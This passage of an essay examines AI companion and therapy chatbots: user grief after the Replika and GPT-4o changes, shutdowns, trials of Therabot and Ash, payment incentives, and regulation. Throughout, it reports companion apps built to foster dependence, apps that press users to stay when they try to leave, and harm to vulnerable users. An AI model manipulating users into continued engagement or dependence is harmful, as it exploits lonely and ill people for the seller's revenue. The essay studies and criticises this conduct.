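The daily counts exaggerate the change, because people posted four times as much afterwards. The share of posts that were negative rose from about 25% to 38%. Negativity did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or around a later Replika update, so the removal is the likely cause. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 did express sadness, and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether. The share of negative posts stayed high for nearly a month, but the data stop at the end of February, so they can't show how long the distress lasted.

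The later, published study, *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (2026), adds the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5. According to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, it draws on 54,861 posts and seven surveys with 1,452 participants. De Freitas, who led the research, writes that users reacted badly to both changes, but Replika's users showed more sadness and more often described a total loss of their companion's persona. In both cases, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to long for the old version.

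Replika users may have reacted more strongly because the product was built for relationships. The difference may also come from what each company changed, since a chatbot lover that suddenly refuses intimacy seems more hurtful than an assistant that has become rather stiff.

To separate mourning from ordinary annoyance, the team asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for good. On a 100-point scale, they rated their expected mourning at 64 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They expected losing a favourite app to disappoint them about as much as losing their Replika, but they expected to mourn the Replika more. However, these were devoted users, recruited through Replika's official forums with the chief executive's help, and they were predicting how they would feel.

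### Paying to get a companion back

Replika and OpenAI both reopened access for paying customers. According to *AI Gossip* (2025), Replika restored only some of its erotic features, which had always required a subscription. OpenAI's decision was more striking because people had been able to get to know GPT-4o for free and now had to subscribe to use it again.

The company may have had ordinary reasons, such as the expense of running an old model and the risk that subscribers would cancel. But some people who had formed a bond for free now had to pay monthly to keep it. This is commodification, and it happened when the buyers were already attached and no other company sold what they wanted. By Satz's test of vulnerability, that was a worse time to start charging than the day they first opened the app.

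Payment didn't necessarily spoil the bond, though it would spoil a Nobel Prize. Some subscribers did complain that their companions had changed. Futurism's *404 Boyfriends* reports users saying that the restored GPT-4o would no longer engage in sexual talk. But they objected to the model's behavior, and would have objected just as much if it had been free.

Radin's distinction between fungible and personal property describes the dispute better. OpenAI treated GPT-4o as fungible and GPT-5 as its replacement. For Rui's partner, GPT-4o was personal, so a more capable model could not replace it.

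Subscribers also had some leverage because they could ask for their money back, while free users could only plead. In the Replika forums, posts about refunds outnumbered posts about mental health problems by five to one. Subscribers had few other rights. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans* argues that the law barely addresses AI companions if the company discloses that they are artificial and they perform as promised. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* points out that users may also lose a companion because they can no longer afford the subscription. People's willingness to pay to recover a companion shows how attached they are, but it doesn't show that the price is fair.

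### Grief and harm

This grief does not by itself prove that AI companions harm people, though critics sometimes treat it as proof. People also grieve for friends and pets without concluding that those relationships were bad for them. Distress at separation is a sign of attachment, including healthy attachment. A defender of the products could read the same Reddit posts as evidence that the companions were worth having.

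Grief alone is not dependence, because dependence has to continue after the benefit has gone. *Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026) describes a case that comes closer. An autistic businesswoman kept paying for subscriptions while she grieved for her Replika partner, Xander, whom a software update had corrupted. But she may have been paying in the hope that he would come back, as people also do for missing pets.

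Grief can also follow a good decision. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married father who played a prince in a chat app, with a female knight to protect him. He was spending more and more time in that world, and by his own account the app was taking him away from a family he loved. He deleted it and afterwards felt empty and "broken". His grief shows how much the knight meant to him, but not whether she was good for him.

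*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) offers a more useful standard. A companion harms its users if they end up worse off overall than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. In the first comparison, grief is weighed against months of comfort, and some users may be better off overall. The second is a stricter test for companies, because a better design might have given the same comfort with a gentler ending.

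An abrupt withdrawal can therefore do harm even if the companion had done its user good. But this harm comes from the company's control over the product, which is Lange's complaint. It doesn't support the fourth premise, that use itself increases the need or the dependence. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence for that premise, because a warm AI made people sadder to see the conversations end.

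### Different losses

People in the trial gained company when they gave up AI, but people in the forums suffered when they lost a companion. These results are compatible because most of the trial's participants lost a convenience, while attached users lost a source of comfort. In the earlier illustration, the man who deleted his app felt worse until his friends came back. The Reddit posts cover only the first few weeks, so they don't show whether anyone was seeing more of their friends by the summer.

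The way the AI was taken away also differed. The trial's participants had volunteered, were being paid and knew when they could start again. None of this was true of Replika's users. Even people with no attachment to ChatGPT were furious in August 2025. ISPR's article reports that one customer cancelled a subscription because OpenAI had deleted "a workflow of 8 models overnight". Some of the distress in the forums may therefore be a reaction to how the companies behaved.

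Researchers could learn more by paying regular users of companion apps to stop for several months and comparing them with others who carried on. They would have to recruit carefully. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives, and it would be reckless to cut such people off at random.

Character.AI's age limit offers a safer test. Users just under 18 lost their open-ended chats, while those just over 18 kept them, and the two groups should otherwise be much alike. If AI companions displace friends, the 17-year-olds should have started seeing their friends more. Some of the younger users will have lied about their age, which would weaken the comparison.

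### Designing an ending

A relationship with an AI companion can go on indefinitely, whereas human relationships end when people move away, drift apart or die. Knox and colleagues point out that the companion's seller has a commercial reason to let it continue. They quote a Replika user who realised that the companion would cease to exist if the account did. The user knew it was a program, but was so worried about who would look after it that they stopped talking to it for a day.

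Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion could mature and become more independent of its user, or that its story could reach a conclusion. The Tamagotchi, an electronic pet, is a precedent. Some that thrived grew up, found a partner and left home, but neglected ones died, which upset the children who owned them.

Many products shut down, whether or not anyone has planned for it. Users of the app Soulmate organised digital funerals when it closed in 2023. Videos of crying children appeared online after Moxie, a social robot for five- to ten-year-olds, was shut down. The therapy app Woebot has closed too. Knox and colleagues propose insurance to keep the servers running, or a contractual duty to publish the code so that users can run it themselves.

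Chinese rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 forbid companies to induce emotional dependence and set requirements for giving notice of a closure and letting users copy their data. Several large platforms removed their user-created companions around that date, although the rules did not require this and other platforms kept theirs. ByteDance's Doubao had announced the removal by 4 July and said people could save their chat histories until 15 October. Alibaba's Qianwen told users to export theirs before the shutdown.

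*When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89 posts about these closures on the social network RedNote, along with 3,430 comments and replies. Many users moved their records to another service, but this didn't always bring back the companion. Some rebuilt companions had the shared history but didn't use it, or sounded like strangers because the same instructions were now given to a different model. One person compared the result to losing a lover for the second time. Other users recognised their companion at once and carried on. Running a companion on a home computer gives the user more control, but one person who was advised to do this replied that they didn't have a computer.

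Data export therefore seems worth requiring, although it will disappoint some people who use it. We can't tell from the posts how many would be disappointed, because the researchers chose the posts for variety. Some users said they would have accepted identity checks or a reasonable charge to keep their companions.

Offering to restore the original companion also helps, at least in a hypothetical case. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update to their companion. When the update made the companion cold towards them, expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100, or 39 if the company offered to restore the original. When the update changed nothing, the same offer raised expected mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect that something had changed.

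Hoping that a companion will return can also keep people from moving on. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who thought a change was reversible kept trying to repair their companion, while those who saw it as final were more inclined to look back on the relationship and accept that it was over. People who had chosen the ending themselves showed more closure. A company should therefore either restore the old companion properly or say clearly that it is gone. Some OpenAI subscribers lost the same companion twice, because the company brought GPT-4o back and then retired it six months later.

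More notice would probably reduce anger more than grief. In the #Keep4o posts, people who felt that OpenAI had forced the change on them were more likely to demand rights and fair treatment. But the share of posts expressing grief or attachment stayed between 13% and 17% however strongly the writer felt coerced, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. The sample was small, but the finding makes sense, because people given a month's warning can save their chats and say goodbye but still lose the companion.

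Gradual endings might work better, because they would give people time to find other company. Poonsiriwong and colleagues have designed screens for a cloud-shaped companion that has a limited life from the start and helps its user practise skills for human relationships before it goes. They have not tested whether people grieve less for it.

A company that charges by the month would lose a customer each time someone successfully gave up their companion. It could avoid this conflict of interest by selling a course of fixed length. The widow might buy three months of evening conversations at a set price, with the companion encouraging her to ring her sister more often towards the end. The seller would earn the same whether or not she had come to depend on the companion, unless it sold her a second course.

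## The record of therapy apps

Treatment normally ends. A woman who panics on buses learns to ride them again and stops seeing her therapist. A therapy app that did the same would escape the loop, because each success would end the user's need for it. Subscription pricing works against this, because the company earns most from users who never cancel.

Human therapists have the same conflict of interest, because many are paid by the session. Professional duty partly restrains it. Dominic Candido, a psychologist in private practice, told Valley News (2026) that he has to act in his patients' best interests and that an app has no such responsibility. Scarcity may restrain it just as much. In a 2025 survey by the American Psychological Association, 40% of psychologists kept a waiting list. When one of them discharges a patient, someone else takes the appointment and the therapist loses no income.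 Software can serve everyone at once, which appeals to people who can't find a therapist, but it also means there is no waiting list to replace users who recover and leave.

Candido lets patients reach him in an emergency but not with an ordinary question, because he thinks a helper who is always available can create dependence. Alison Darcy, who founded the therapy app Woebot, saw constant availability as a strength. Woebot Health's *Solome Tibebu Interviews Our Founder* reports that people had their longest conversations with the app between 2 and 5 a.m., when little other help was available, and describes her hope of supporting people "over the course of a lifetime". That describes a continuing relationship more than a course of treatment, though a family doctor might reasonably hope for the same.

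High engagement is also harder to interpret in treatment. Patients who skip their exercises or give up after one session may need to engage more. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) made higher engagement the goal of a randomised trial in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*. CBT teaches people to change unhelpful habits of thought and behaviour, which takes practice. A therapy app therefore has a good reason to encourage people to return at first, and should be judged by whether it stops doing so once they are well.

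### The Therabot trial

The best evidence that a generative chatbot can treat illness comes from a randomised trial of Therabot, which the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz have been developing at Dartmouth College since 2019. They published the trial in the journal *NEJM AI* in March 2025. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), it enrolled 210 people who had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

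Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes an eight-week trial of Therabot. For the first four weeks, the app asked people how they were feeling, and they could talk to it as much as they liked. For the next four, the app stopped prompting them, but they could still start conversations. Symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average, symptoms of anxiety by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. Almost three-quarters of the Therabot group were receiving no other treatment at the time.

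These percentages compare Therabot's users with their own condition at the start. Some people on waiting lists get better too, so the app's contribution is smaller than 51%. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) confirms that Therabot still beat the waiting list on all three conditions. But comparing the app with a waiting list doesn't reveal which part of it helped. It may have been the CBT techniques, or people may have benefited from having something patient to talk to, in which case a good companion might have provided some of the same benefit.

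Participants used Therabot for about six hours each, which Dartmouth equates to eight therapy sessions. Character.AI's average user spends that long on the app in three days, so the trial tested a modest dose. It also tested software and staff together. Shastri (2025) reports in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* that a human monitored every interaction and stepped in if a reply was harmful or departed from good practice. Across 106 users, that meant monitoring more than 600 hours of conversation. Heinz said at the time that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. UTHealth Houston's *AI in Mind* (2025) adds that the trial took place under ideal conditions, so nobody knows how well Therabot would do in a busy clinic.

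Users became attached to Therabot. Jacobson was surprised that people treated it almost like a friend. They rated their "therapeutic alliance" with it (the trust and collaboration between patient and carer) about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. Heinz told Valley News that some users seemed disappointed when the trial ended, and that his team now builds a formal hand-off into the end of each study. He also pointed out that patients can become too dependent on human therapists.

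The improvement in the Therabot trial lasted through the second month, when the prompts had stopped, which is encouraging. But participants still had the app, so the trial does not show whether they would have stayed well without it, or whether those who recovered would have stopped using it. Those two results would be the best evidence of whether Therabot avoids the loop.

In August 2026 Therabot was still available only in research studies, and Heinz could not say when, or whether, it would reach the market. He and Jacobson have founded a company, Therabot Labs, to release it eventually. Two unconnected products have also adopted the name Therabot, one of them a subscription app with mood tracking.

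### Less impressive averages

Pooled results are weaker than Therabot's. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a meta-analysis from November 2026, combined ten studies of depression with 1,301 participants. The chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th to about the 34th percentile of severity. In eight studies of anxiety with 1,161 participants, they made no detectable difference, and the margin of error rules out an average benefit of more than about 0.15 standard deviations. The depression results varied widely between studies, so some chatbots probably work much better than others.

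The meta-analysis measured symptoms when the programmes ended, so it can't show who became dependent. Some reviews also group very different products together. *The Digital Mirror*, a 2026 review, lists both Woebot and Replika as therapy systems that seem to reduce anxiety and depression in the short term. Woebot guided people through CBT exercises, while Replika sells voice calls and relationship modes, so a combined finding can't show whether aiming at recovery makes a difference. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist, has asked Congress to increase public funding for long-term studies of chatbots' benefits and dangers, according to Harvard Medicine.

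### Woebot and the cost of calling it treatment

Woebot came closer than most therapy apps to becoming a recognised treatment. It launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, and in 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave a version for postpartum depression its "breakthrough device" designation, which speeds up a review but isn't an approval. The company closed the app on 30 June 2025. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports that users could download their conversations until that day and that the company promised to anonymise all account data a month after the closure. Character.AI's users got much less protection when it was sold.

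*What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that Darcy, speaking to the health news site STAT, blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. Generative AI added to the difficulty, because the agency had not explained how developers should test products that use large language models. Nine people stayed on to build something new that the FDA would not regulate. Darcy's choice of what to build next is consistent with her explanation, though a founder whose product had not made enough money might also prefer to blame a regulator.

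Another founder, Joe Braidwood, shut down his therapy app, Yara AI, in 2025 after deciding that it was too dangerous (Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*). He wrote that AI becomes dangerous "the moment someone truly vulnerable reaches out", in a post quoted in *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (Behavioral Health Business, 2025). This is a particular problem for therapy apps, because their advertising attracts people who are ill.

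The FDA treats software as a medical device if its maker offers it for diagnosing or treating a disease, but leaves most low-risk "general wellness" products alone. It convened an advisory committee on generative mental health devices in November 2025. Two months later its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the agency should "get out of the way as a regulator", and the agency widened the range of digital health tools it leaves alone. Megan Coder, a vice president of the Society for Digital Mental Health, described this record in a 2026 presentation and noted that the FDA had not cleared any generative mental health device. Heinz doubts that the FDA will ever approve Therabot, because the agency is used to judging products that don't keep changing.

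A company that says its chatbot treats depression therefore needs clearance from an agency that has never cleared such a product, while one that offers "support" for wellbeing can start selling immediately. This encourages companies to be vague about what their products are for. It also weakens the main reason to expect a therapy app to escape the loop, because support, unlike treatment for depression, has no point at which the user has recovered and can stop.

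### What Illinois banned

In 2025, Illinois banned products that claim to provide mental health treatment, with fines of up to $10,000. Nevada passed a similar ban with fines of up to $15,000. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois department that licenses professionals, told Shastri that the goal was to make sure only licensed therapists do therapy.

Because the ban depends on what a seller claims, sellers may be able to avoid it by changing their claims. Earkick had started using the word "therapist" for its chatbot after users did so in reviews, so that people searching for a therapist would find the app. In September 2025 it changed the description on its website from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". It did not block users in Illinois, and its chief executive called the law "very muddy". ChatGPT falls outside many of the new state laws because OpenAI doesn't market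 it as therapy, although a great many people use it that way.

Honest labels still matter, because someone who believes an app is a therapist may stop looking for a real one. But a chatbot can foster just as much dependence after it is relabelled. Vermont's law, signed in June 2026, instead requires a licensed professional to review mental health advice written by AI before it reaches a patient. This is stricter than the monitoring in the Therabot trial, and it means the software is limited by the same shortage of professionals it was supposed to overcome.

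### Ash

Slingshot AI makes a therapy app called Ash. The company's press release of July 2025, *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*, announced $93 million in total funding, 50,000 test users and a free app. An investor told Tech Brew (2025) that he saw the company's data as its competitive advantage. Although the press release had described Ash as designed for therapy, in later slides for the FDA Slingshot quoted its own website as saying that Ash "isn't designed to treat, track or diagnose disorders". The company asked the agency to apply existing guidance on general wellness.

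In its slides, Slingshot AI also says that Ash discourages long use, doesn't support endless conversations and encourages people to spend time with others, which few companion makers promise. In one example, a user is tired at 3 a.m. but wants to keep talking. A rival AI suggests several topics, while Ash says it might be a good time to get some rest. De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps doing the opposite, pressing users to stay when they said goodbye. But Slingshot AI chose its own example, and a similar audit of Ash would show how often it lets users leave.

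According to the slides, 72% of Ash's users became less lonely over ten weeks, 75% felt more socially connected, and people gained one new relationship they could rely on. The research behind such claims has no control group. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety. Some of the researchers work for Slingshot. Over ten weeks, depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79, both large changes. But people often download such an app at a low point, and some would have recovered without it.

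The average also obscures large differences between participants. Hull and colleagues classed 57.2% of participants as not responding, 37.1% as improving and 5.7% as improving rapidly, so a minority seems to have got most of the benefit. Even The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study*, whose author is a consultant to Slingshot, discusses the risk that AI may not help the people who need it most. Slingshot's page in Apple's App Store doesn't mention these limits. It says that users have about one more meaningful real-world relationship on average, but that figure covers only people who talk to Ash at least a few times a week, so it excludes anyone who felt no better and stopped using the app.

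A later study of Ash, *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), addresses dependence more directly. All four of its measures of engagement predicted how strong a bond people had with Ash after four weeks, but improvement in daily functioning was associated mainly with how consistently they used it. If this holds up, a few short chats every week might bring most of the benefit, while longer use would mainly deepen the attachment. The study reports no sign that Ash isolated people. It also acknowledges that people may have dropped out because they were doing very badly or because they felt well enough to stop. Evaluating a therapy app requires distinguishing these failures from these successes.

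Slingshot AI withdrew its app Ash from the United Kingdom in January 2026, six months after launching it there. Its chief executive told users that there was no clear regulatory pathway for wellbeing products, and the law firm CMS agrees that British rules leave it unclear when mental health AI counts as a medical device. The company had already blocked access in Illinois. At the end of October 2026, Ash was still on sale to adults in the American App Store, where the company promises "long-term growth" and weekly insights. One enthusiastic reviewer there calls it "great as a companion" on outings when being alone is hard.

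### AI sold as protection from AI

Talkspace, an American online therapy company, comes close to advertising AI as a remedy for harm that AI has caused. In June 2026 it launched Tee, an AI "mental health guide" that costs $19.99 a month after a free week. Its chief executive, Jon Cohen, told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that millions of people a week discuss their mental health with bots not built for the purpose, and that there had been "some real disasters". He said Talkspace entered the market because "people need a safe alternative".

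Slingshot makes a similar case. When people in Illinois tried to download Ash in 2025, they saw a message urging them to write to their legislators and criticizing the law for leaving unregulated chatbots "free to cause harm". The company's head of research, Caitlin Stamatis, says the alternative for many people is "ChatGPT – or nothing". Coder's presentation makes the argument at greater length. It lists four lawsuits over young people who died by suicide after using Character.AI or ChatGPT, then turns to "purpose-built" mental health AI, with Ash as its case study.

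According to Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, Heinz told the news site SFGATE that the use of general models for therapy has made purpose-built tools more necessary. The app maker Veisund published *red flags in a mental-health chatbot* (Moen, 2026), a checklist for people who have begun to doubt the chatbot they confide in. The checklist doesn't call any app safe, but the page includes a link to download Veisund's own app.

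These sellers appeal more to people who worry about AI than to people it has already hurt. Products made specifically for people dependent on another chatbot are hard to find. The sellers did not create the danger they warn about, since Talkspace and Slingshot compete with OpenAI for the same conversations. Like dentists, they can fairly profit from the problem if their remedy works.

There is little evidence yet on whether therapy apps are safer than general chatbots. Cohen points to Tee's safeguards, which include software that flags signs of suicide risk or delusion and a live clinician who decides what to do next. These precautions are sensible, and a general chatbot may lack them, but having them doesn't show that Tee is safer. Slingshot's slides set Ash's good answers beside poor ones from an unnamed "AI not designed for wellbeing". A fair test would assign people at random to a therapy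 app or a general chatbot. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, dividing 185 adults between a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and a group that only filled in questionnaires. A trial with about 60 people in each group can compare average moods, but it would take many thousands to show which product is safer in a rare crisis.

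The strict form could become fully true if a "safe" alternative also turned out to be habit-forming. For example, a man who left ChatGPT because he was confiding in it every night might start paying Talkspace to confide in Tee every night.

### Who pays

Talkspace has not settled who should pay for Tee. Cohen told the Chamber that the company was still working out its pricing, that he hoped to sell Tee to employers, and that talks with insurers had begun. The choice matters because payers reward different things. The table compares what a seller would earn from two imaginary users, one who recovers and leaves after three months and one who feels better after each chat but remains ill and stays for a year. All the figures except the subscription price are hypothetical.

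| Payer and terms | Revenue from the user who recovers | Revenue from the user who stays ill |
|---|---|---|
| User, $19.99 a month | $60 | $240 |
| Employer, $24 a year for each member of staff | $24 | $24 |
| Insurer, $50 for each weekly session | $650 | $2,600 |
| Public health service, $200 if the patient is well after a year | $200 | $0 |

When users pay for a therapy app by the month, its seller has the same incentive as the seller of a companion subscription. A flat fee from an employer removes the incentive to keep people ill but doesn't reward the seller for making them well. Employers may judge the app by how often people use it, as New York officials did when they counted daily interactions with ElliQ as a success.

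Insurers are in a better position to demand evidence. Cohen expects them to "wait and see what the results are" before they pay for an AI guide. But a company paid by the session earns more when patients book more sessions. Insurers and other health plans covered 459,700 Talkspace therapy sessions in the last quarter of 2025, 36% more than a year earlier. Talkspace also makes AI-generated podcasts for patients, and it reports that those who listen are 30% more likely to book another session. This may be because patients who are already keen on therapy are more likely to listen. If the podcasts do lead to more bookings, that is good for patients who would otherwise have given up too soon, but less so for those who were ready to stop.

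Most insurance plans cover Siggy, which launched in November 2026, and a licensed clinician makes every treatment decision. The clinician can decide that a patient no longer needs care, although the company advertises the care as "continuous" and gives patients a new score every day.

A public health service with a fixed budget has the strongest reason to want patients to recover and leave, because other people are waiting. It could pay the seller for results, as in the table, but the seller might then turn away the sickest applicants. Investors currently fund Ash, so its present behaviour is weak evidence of what Slingshot will do when it needs revenue.

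### A waiting list or nothing

Defenders of therapy apps argue that for many people the choice is between software and no help at all. Jacobson says the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that 137 million Americans live in areas short of mental health professionals. Across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, 60% of people who need mental health care can't get it, compared with 3.8% for general medical care, according to figures Coder cites. Price keeps others away, since more than a third of American psychologists accept no health insurance.

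This makes the Therabot trial more relevant than its critics might allow. Many patients are in the same position as its waiting-list comparison group, even though researchers often regard a waiting list as easy to beat. Someone with untreated depression doesn't need to know whether Therabot is as good as a therapist they can't see. The French trial, in which personal conversations with AI made people lonelier, is a weaker guide here because it tested ordinary AI tools rather than a supervised treatment for people with a diagnosis.

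Removing an app doesn't send its users to a therapist either. After Ash became unavailable in the United Kingdom, Slingshot surveyed its users, and 27% said they had turned to general-purpose AI and 26% to no support at all. These are the company's own figures and don't account for the other 47%, but Coder reports that users largely did not move to a therapist. Jacobson objects that Illinois gave developers no clear way to prove that an app is safe and effective, and a ban without one keeps out good apps as well as bad ones.

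Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws on behalf of social workers, replied that offering "a bot" to someone with a serious illness because of a staff shortage is "such a privileged position". He has a point about the people most at risk, for whom a bad answer could be fatal. The shortage can't justify selling an app that doesn't work, or selling one without staff to read the conversations if it works only with that supervision. But it does give health services a reason to test supervised apps with people already waiting for care, and to keep checking on those people after they stop using the apps.

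## Does freedom of choice answer the argument?

A health service can decide which apps its patients should try, but most users of AI companions chose the app themselves, outside any medical care. According to the freedom-of-choice defence, other people should not interfere when competent adults knowingly choose these products. Its supporters can accept that some users end up lonelier and still argue that those users were entitled to take the risk.

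### The defence at its strongest

The widow who pays $20 a month for her evening companion knows things that no regulator does, such as which hours are worst and why she couldn't face the bereavement group. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that ordinary people have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anybody else's about their own feelings and circumstances. That knowledge matters even more when a product's effects differ so much between people. The French trial found that personal conversations with AI made people lonelier on average, but the widow is deciding for herself, and the effect on her may differ from the average.

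It is also up to her to decide how much the relief matters. Suppose the app makes her evenings bearable for a year but leads her to lose one friendship. Some people would refuse that trade and others would gladly accept it, and we can't tell from a loneliness scale which of them is making a mistake. We let adults climb mountains and work eighty-hour weeks, although both can be hard on their families.

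Taking companions away can be insulting as well as painful. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years when Chinese platforms shut down their companions in July 2026. She says in the Associated Press' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) that it was "like we were forced to be separated by our parents". A ban treats a grown woman's attachment as something for her elders to correct. It may also isolate her further, because people who find the attachment embarrassing are unlikely to tell their friends why they are grieving.

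Imperfect company may also be better than none. Amy Sutton, a UK therapist, raised this objection to China's restrictions in TechRadar's *Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful*. She blames the demand for AI companions partly on the closure of meeting places such as pubs and youth clubs, and on underfunded mental health services. Banning apps that relieve the resulting loneliness "may just push the issue elsewhere", she said. Zhang (2026), in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, likewise urges policymakers to look for ways to support people who want comfort.

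Sutton's prediction has partly come true. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, ByteDance redirected users of Doubao, its general assistant, to Maoxiang, its app for chatting with characters.

EducationHQ's *China has cracked down on AI companions*, by contrast, argues that restrictions could break a spiral of loneliness. Loneliness makes people more sensitive to social threats, so they turn to an AI friend that poses none, and this may make them lonelier. The trial in which people gave up AI for two weeks lends this some support, but few participants had been using AI for company. People who turned to an AI companion because they had nobody else may have no one to go back to if they lose access to it.

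Sutton still wants more regulation, and says that most AI tools are "designed to keep users coming back for more". One can defend people's right to use a product without defending how its maker built it, but the freedom-of-choice defence tends to conflate the two. It also assumes that the buyer knows what she is getting, that her preferences are her own, that she can act on them, and that she alone bears the consequences.

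### What the buyer cannot see

The widow knows that her companion is software, but she doesn't know how warm the company has made it, whether anyone tested its goodbyes to see which kept people talking, or whether next month's update will change either. She also can't easily tell how it is affecting her over time. She feels the relief every evening, but the phone calls it displaces are harder to notice because they never happen. She has only her own experience to go by, whereas researchers needed thousands of participants and a control group to detect that kind of loss.

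A defender can fairly answer that nobody foresees the long-term effects of a marriage or a career either. If the company knows no more than the widow about these effects, it hasn't taken advantage of her. The objection is stronger if the company knows more than she does, for example because it has records of how people's use shifted after each change to the model.

Mill would not object to making the company share that knowledge. He thought the state could require a warning label on poisons without violating anyone's liberty, because "the buyer cannot wish not to know" that the contents are poisonous. But the most common label for AI companions is a different one, a notice that the user is not talking to a human. According to Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York legislator Alex Bores argues that people can know this and still slip into treating the AI as a person,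 so a reminder "interrupts that process".

He is right about the slipping. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that answered people with open-ended questions. His secretary knew what it was, but she still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Figueroa (2026) retells the story in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* as an early case of emotional engagement with software. The story also suggests that reminding people of what they already know may not do much.

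Interviews with current users support the same conclusion. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. Recognising the risks did not lead them to stop. They tried to limit their use, coped with stigma and resigned themselves to having little privacy. The study could hardly have found otherwise, because its sample of long-term users left out anyone who had recognised the risks and quit early. Still, it shows that some well-informed people continue despite their worries.

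Eom and her co-authors object that companies advertise emotional connection but disclaim responsibility for emotional outcomes, so when someone gets hurt, the fault seems to lie in that person's failure to keep a sensible distance. Sociologists call it "responsibilization" when institutions treat people as free choosers and then hold them responsible for results that others largely control. In Eom and colleagues' view, the company controls whether a user's relationship with an AI companion continues, but responsibility for dealing with the consequences falls on the user.

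The freedom-of-choice defence can make the same move, from "she was free to buy it" to "whatever happens next is her own responsibility". The second claim doesn't follow from the first. A restaurant that poisons its diners is still to blame, even though they chose freely to eat there.

### When the product shapes the preference

Suppose that after a year the widow says she prefers her companion to most people. Her preference doesn't prove that the product suits her, because the product helped to create it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm AI made people more inclined to seek AI companionship, and they sometimes wanted the AI more while liking it less. If a preference created by a product were enough to justify it, any product that was good enough at making people attached to it would be justified.

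If we accepted that argument without qualification, we would have to discount every preference that an experience has shaped, and few would be left. We would have to discount the love of the piano that comes from taking lessons, and parents' love for children they would not have missed if they had never had them.

A better test may be to tell people how their preference came about and see whether they still endorse it. A piano pupil who learned that her teacher had picked each piece to make her love music would probably be touched. The widow might feel differently if she learned that the company had released whichever version of her companion kept people logged on longest. The test isn't perfect, because someone who is very attached might continue anyway. But it separates influence that a company could openly admit from influence that works better when people don't know about it.

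The company could also ask new customers what they hope their lives will be like in a year, and remind them of their answers later. The widow might say she wants to ring her sister every Thursday. Her earlier wishes shouldn't automatically win, since she expressed them three months after a funeral, when she wasn't thinking her clearest. But they would at least give her something to judge by besides the preference the app has helped to form.

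### Using it more than one means to

People may also do what they don't want to do. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song measured this for social media in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. They paid some participants to spend less time on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and similar services for about three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit.

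Another group received software that let them set daily limits on their own future use. Nobody paid them to set limits, but their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People who used these services exactly as much as they wanted would have no reason to set limits. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

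The experiment did not study AI companions, so the 31% figure may not apply to them. Talking to a companion takes more effort than scrolling through videos, which should make it easier to stop, but a companion can also ask why the user is leaving, which may make it harder. The figure also depends on the model's assumptions, and even if it applied exactly, people would still want more than two-thirds of their use.

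A self-control problem is a good reason to give users better tools, but a poor reason to let the state decide how long they should talk. If the widow decides at breakfast to stop at ten o'clock, an app that holds her to that limit is carrying out her own decision, even if she wants to continue when the time comes. A company that refused to offer such limits, or made them hard to find, could not easily claim to respect her choice.

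### Company that other people lose

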